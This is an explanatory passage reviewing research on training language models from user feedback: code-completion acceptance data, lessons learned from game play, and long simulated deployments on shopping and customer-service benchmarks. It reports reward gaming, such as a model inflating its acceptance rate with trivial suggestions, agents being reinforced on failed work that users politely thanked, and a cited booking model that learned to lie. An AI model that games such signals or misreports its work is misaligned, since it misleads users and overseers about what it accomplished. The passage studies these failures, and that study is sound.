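Programmers also provide feedback by finishing the code themselves. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code completion model at the cloud business of Tencent, the Chinese technology company, that is trained on the code people finally leave in a file. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks what the programmer writes between those two points, whether they accept the suggestion, change it or ignore it. Once the programmer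 moves to another file or alters the surrounding code, the system treats whatever is in the gap as the correct answer. A larger model trims this answer to the part the programmer needed at the time and removes unsuitable examples.

Over five months of improvements to this process, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Users outside the company showed a similar gain:

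| Outside users | Ordinary training | Echo |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 25.01% | 37.55% |
| Share of code written by the model | 36.05% | 40.58% |

A model trained on data from one company's staff also helped people outside the company, which is evidence against audience overfitting, at least among programmers. The main training set had 50,000 examples, less than 2% of the requests the company's 10,000 daily users made in a day.

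Acceptance rose by half among outside users, but the share of code that the model wrote rose by only an eighth, possibly because the new model made fewer or shorter suggestions. GitHub's experience suggests that Dong and colleagues are wrong to describe both measures as impossible to game. A model could get a very high acceptance rate by mostly suggesting closing brackets.

The Echo team also had to teach the model when to suggest nothing, for example while someone is deleting code. With 50,000 examples, the best mixture had one empty answer for every ten with code. More empty answers made the model too reluctant to offer suggestions, because giving an empty answer is an easy pattern to learn. The finished code isn't always a good answer to train on, since it may be a quick fix that the programmer means to replace.

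A method from Microsoft trains a model on what happens after each action, without needing a person to correct it. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play two small text games without telling them the rules. After each batch of games, a model wrote general lessons from the game's messages, such as which moves had led to a hole. The researchers then trained it to play as if it could see those lessons, and repeated the process with the improved model.

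In *Frozen Lake*, where the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole, a small model won 7.3% of games at first and 31.1% after training on lessons from its own play. With lessons from a larger model, it won only 22.7%, perhaps because some of the larger model's strategies were too difficult for it. This supports the case for on-policy data, but the experiment had no human users. The game always registers correctly whether the player has fallen into a hole, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when feedback is misleading, as when people thank an assistant that has failed.

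### When a small model improves and when it decays

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a model learns from such reactions for weeks or months. The study used two language models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day. At night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted, and the updated model attempted the next day's tasks. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated deployments, some for a year.

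In most runs, the model worked in a simulated online shop called WebShop, where it had to find and buy a product that matched a request. The simulated shopper knew whether the purchase was right. The first experiment compared different judges, with a maximum score of 100:

| Who chose the attempts to learn from | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| A program that knew the true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user, through clear statements read without error | 41.6 |
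| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

A model that judged itself improved quickly, to an average score of 55 by day 7, but then lost most of that gain and did not recover it in longer runs. Models that judged themselves after hearing the user ended the year with an average score of 5, while the one that learned from true outcomes scored 61.

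Kongsilp then built a separate judge, a small model that scored the user's reaction and did not change during the run. The first version worked fairly well with simulated shoppers who reacted plainly. Kongsilp rebuilt the judge using a larger model's labels and tested it with more realistic shoppers, some of whom gave up politely. One shopper thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, though it had bought nothing for them, and the judge gave this reaction the top score. In three of five runs, the assistant learned from such reactions on the first night, fell to scores of 0 to 3 the next day and never recovered.

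A third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. It mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached by training on true outcomes. But the stricter check also excluded most of the good attempts, so the model learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though failures made up at most a tenth of the attempts they had learned from. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined.

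The other benchmark, τ²-bench, has an agent change bookings, orders and phone plans for simulated customers. These customers see the conversation but not the company's database, so they can't tell whether the agent has made the change. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Unlike the booking model that Williams and colleagues trained, this agent didn't need to lie, because customers were often satisfied when it hadn't done the work.

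A weak model is especially vulnerable to this. Suppose an agent succeeds at 15 of 100 tasks, and customers clearly approve of half the successes and a fifth of the failures. The judge accepts 7.5 successes and 17 failures, so 69% of the attempts it accepts are failures. With 80 successes, it would accept 40 successes and 4 failures, and only 9% would be failures. Composer and other strong models may therefore start with far fewer failures in their training data, but the remaining errors will tend to be ones that users can't see.

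Kongsilp concludes that learning from users kept working only where the judge kept failures out of the training data and the user could see the outcome. Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 0 to 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

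Meeting both conditions did not guarantee lasting improvement, since the gains faded in some runs. Correct lessons can also cover some tasks much more than others. On τ²-bench, about three quarters of the lessons from true outcomes concerned airlines, where the models succeeded most often. The larger model's score rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on phone support, which it had never practised.

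All the users in the study were simulated, and the shopping models mostly learned to complete a purchase, which is a very simple skill. Before training, they bought something in 19% of test tasks. The models trained on true outcomes bought something in 99%, but their purchases matched the requests no better. A model with more to learn might improve more slowly or decay differently.

Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do as well as what they say, because a shopper can be polite and still leave without buying. Cursor and Echo already do this with code. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes a system that combines completed purchases with instructions shoppers give during the conversation. It reports better recommendations and more helpful replies in tests on real shopping logs.

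Clear verdicts may also become scarcer as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to work in the background for hours and get feedback less often, but on a finished result rather than a single edit. Tan and colleagues studied assistants that get one verdict per task. Their system saves a copy of the files, makes extra attempts when the computer is free, and has the model score them, guided by the user's verdict on the original attempt. On series of 1,800 and 2,000 tasks, this improved performance more than the other methods they tried.

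That seems to conflict with Kongsilp's result, in which models that judged their own work after seeing the user's response had returned to their starting performance after about 420 tasks. But Tan and colleagues used larger models, and their simulated user checked the finished files against a detailed marking scheme, so it could tell whether the assistant had done the work.
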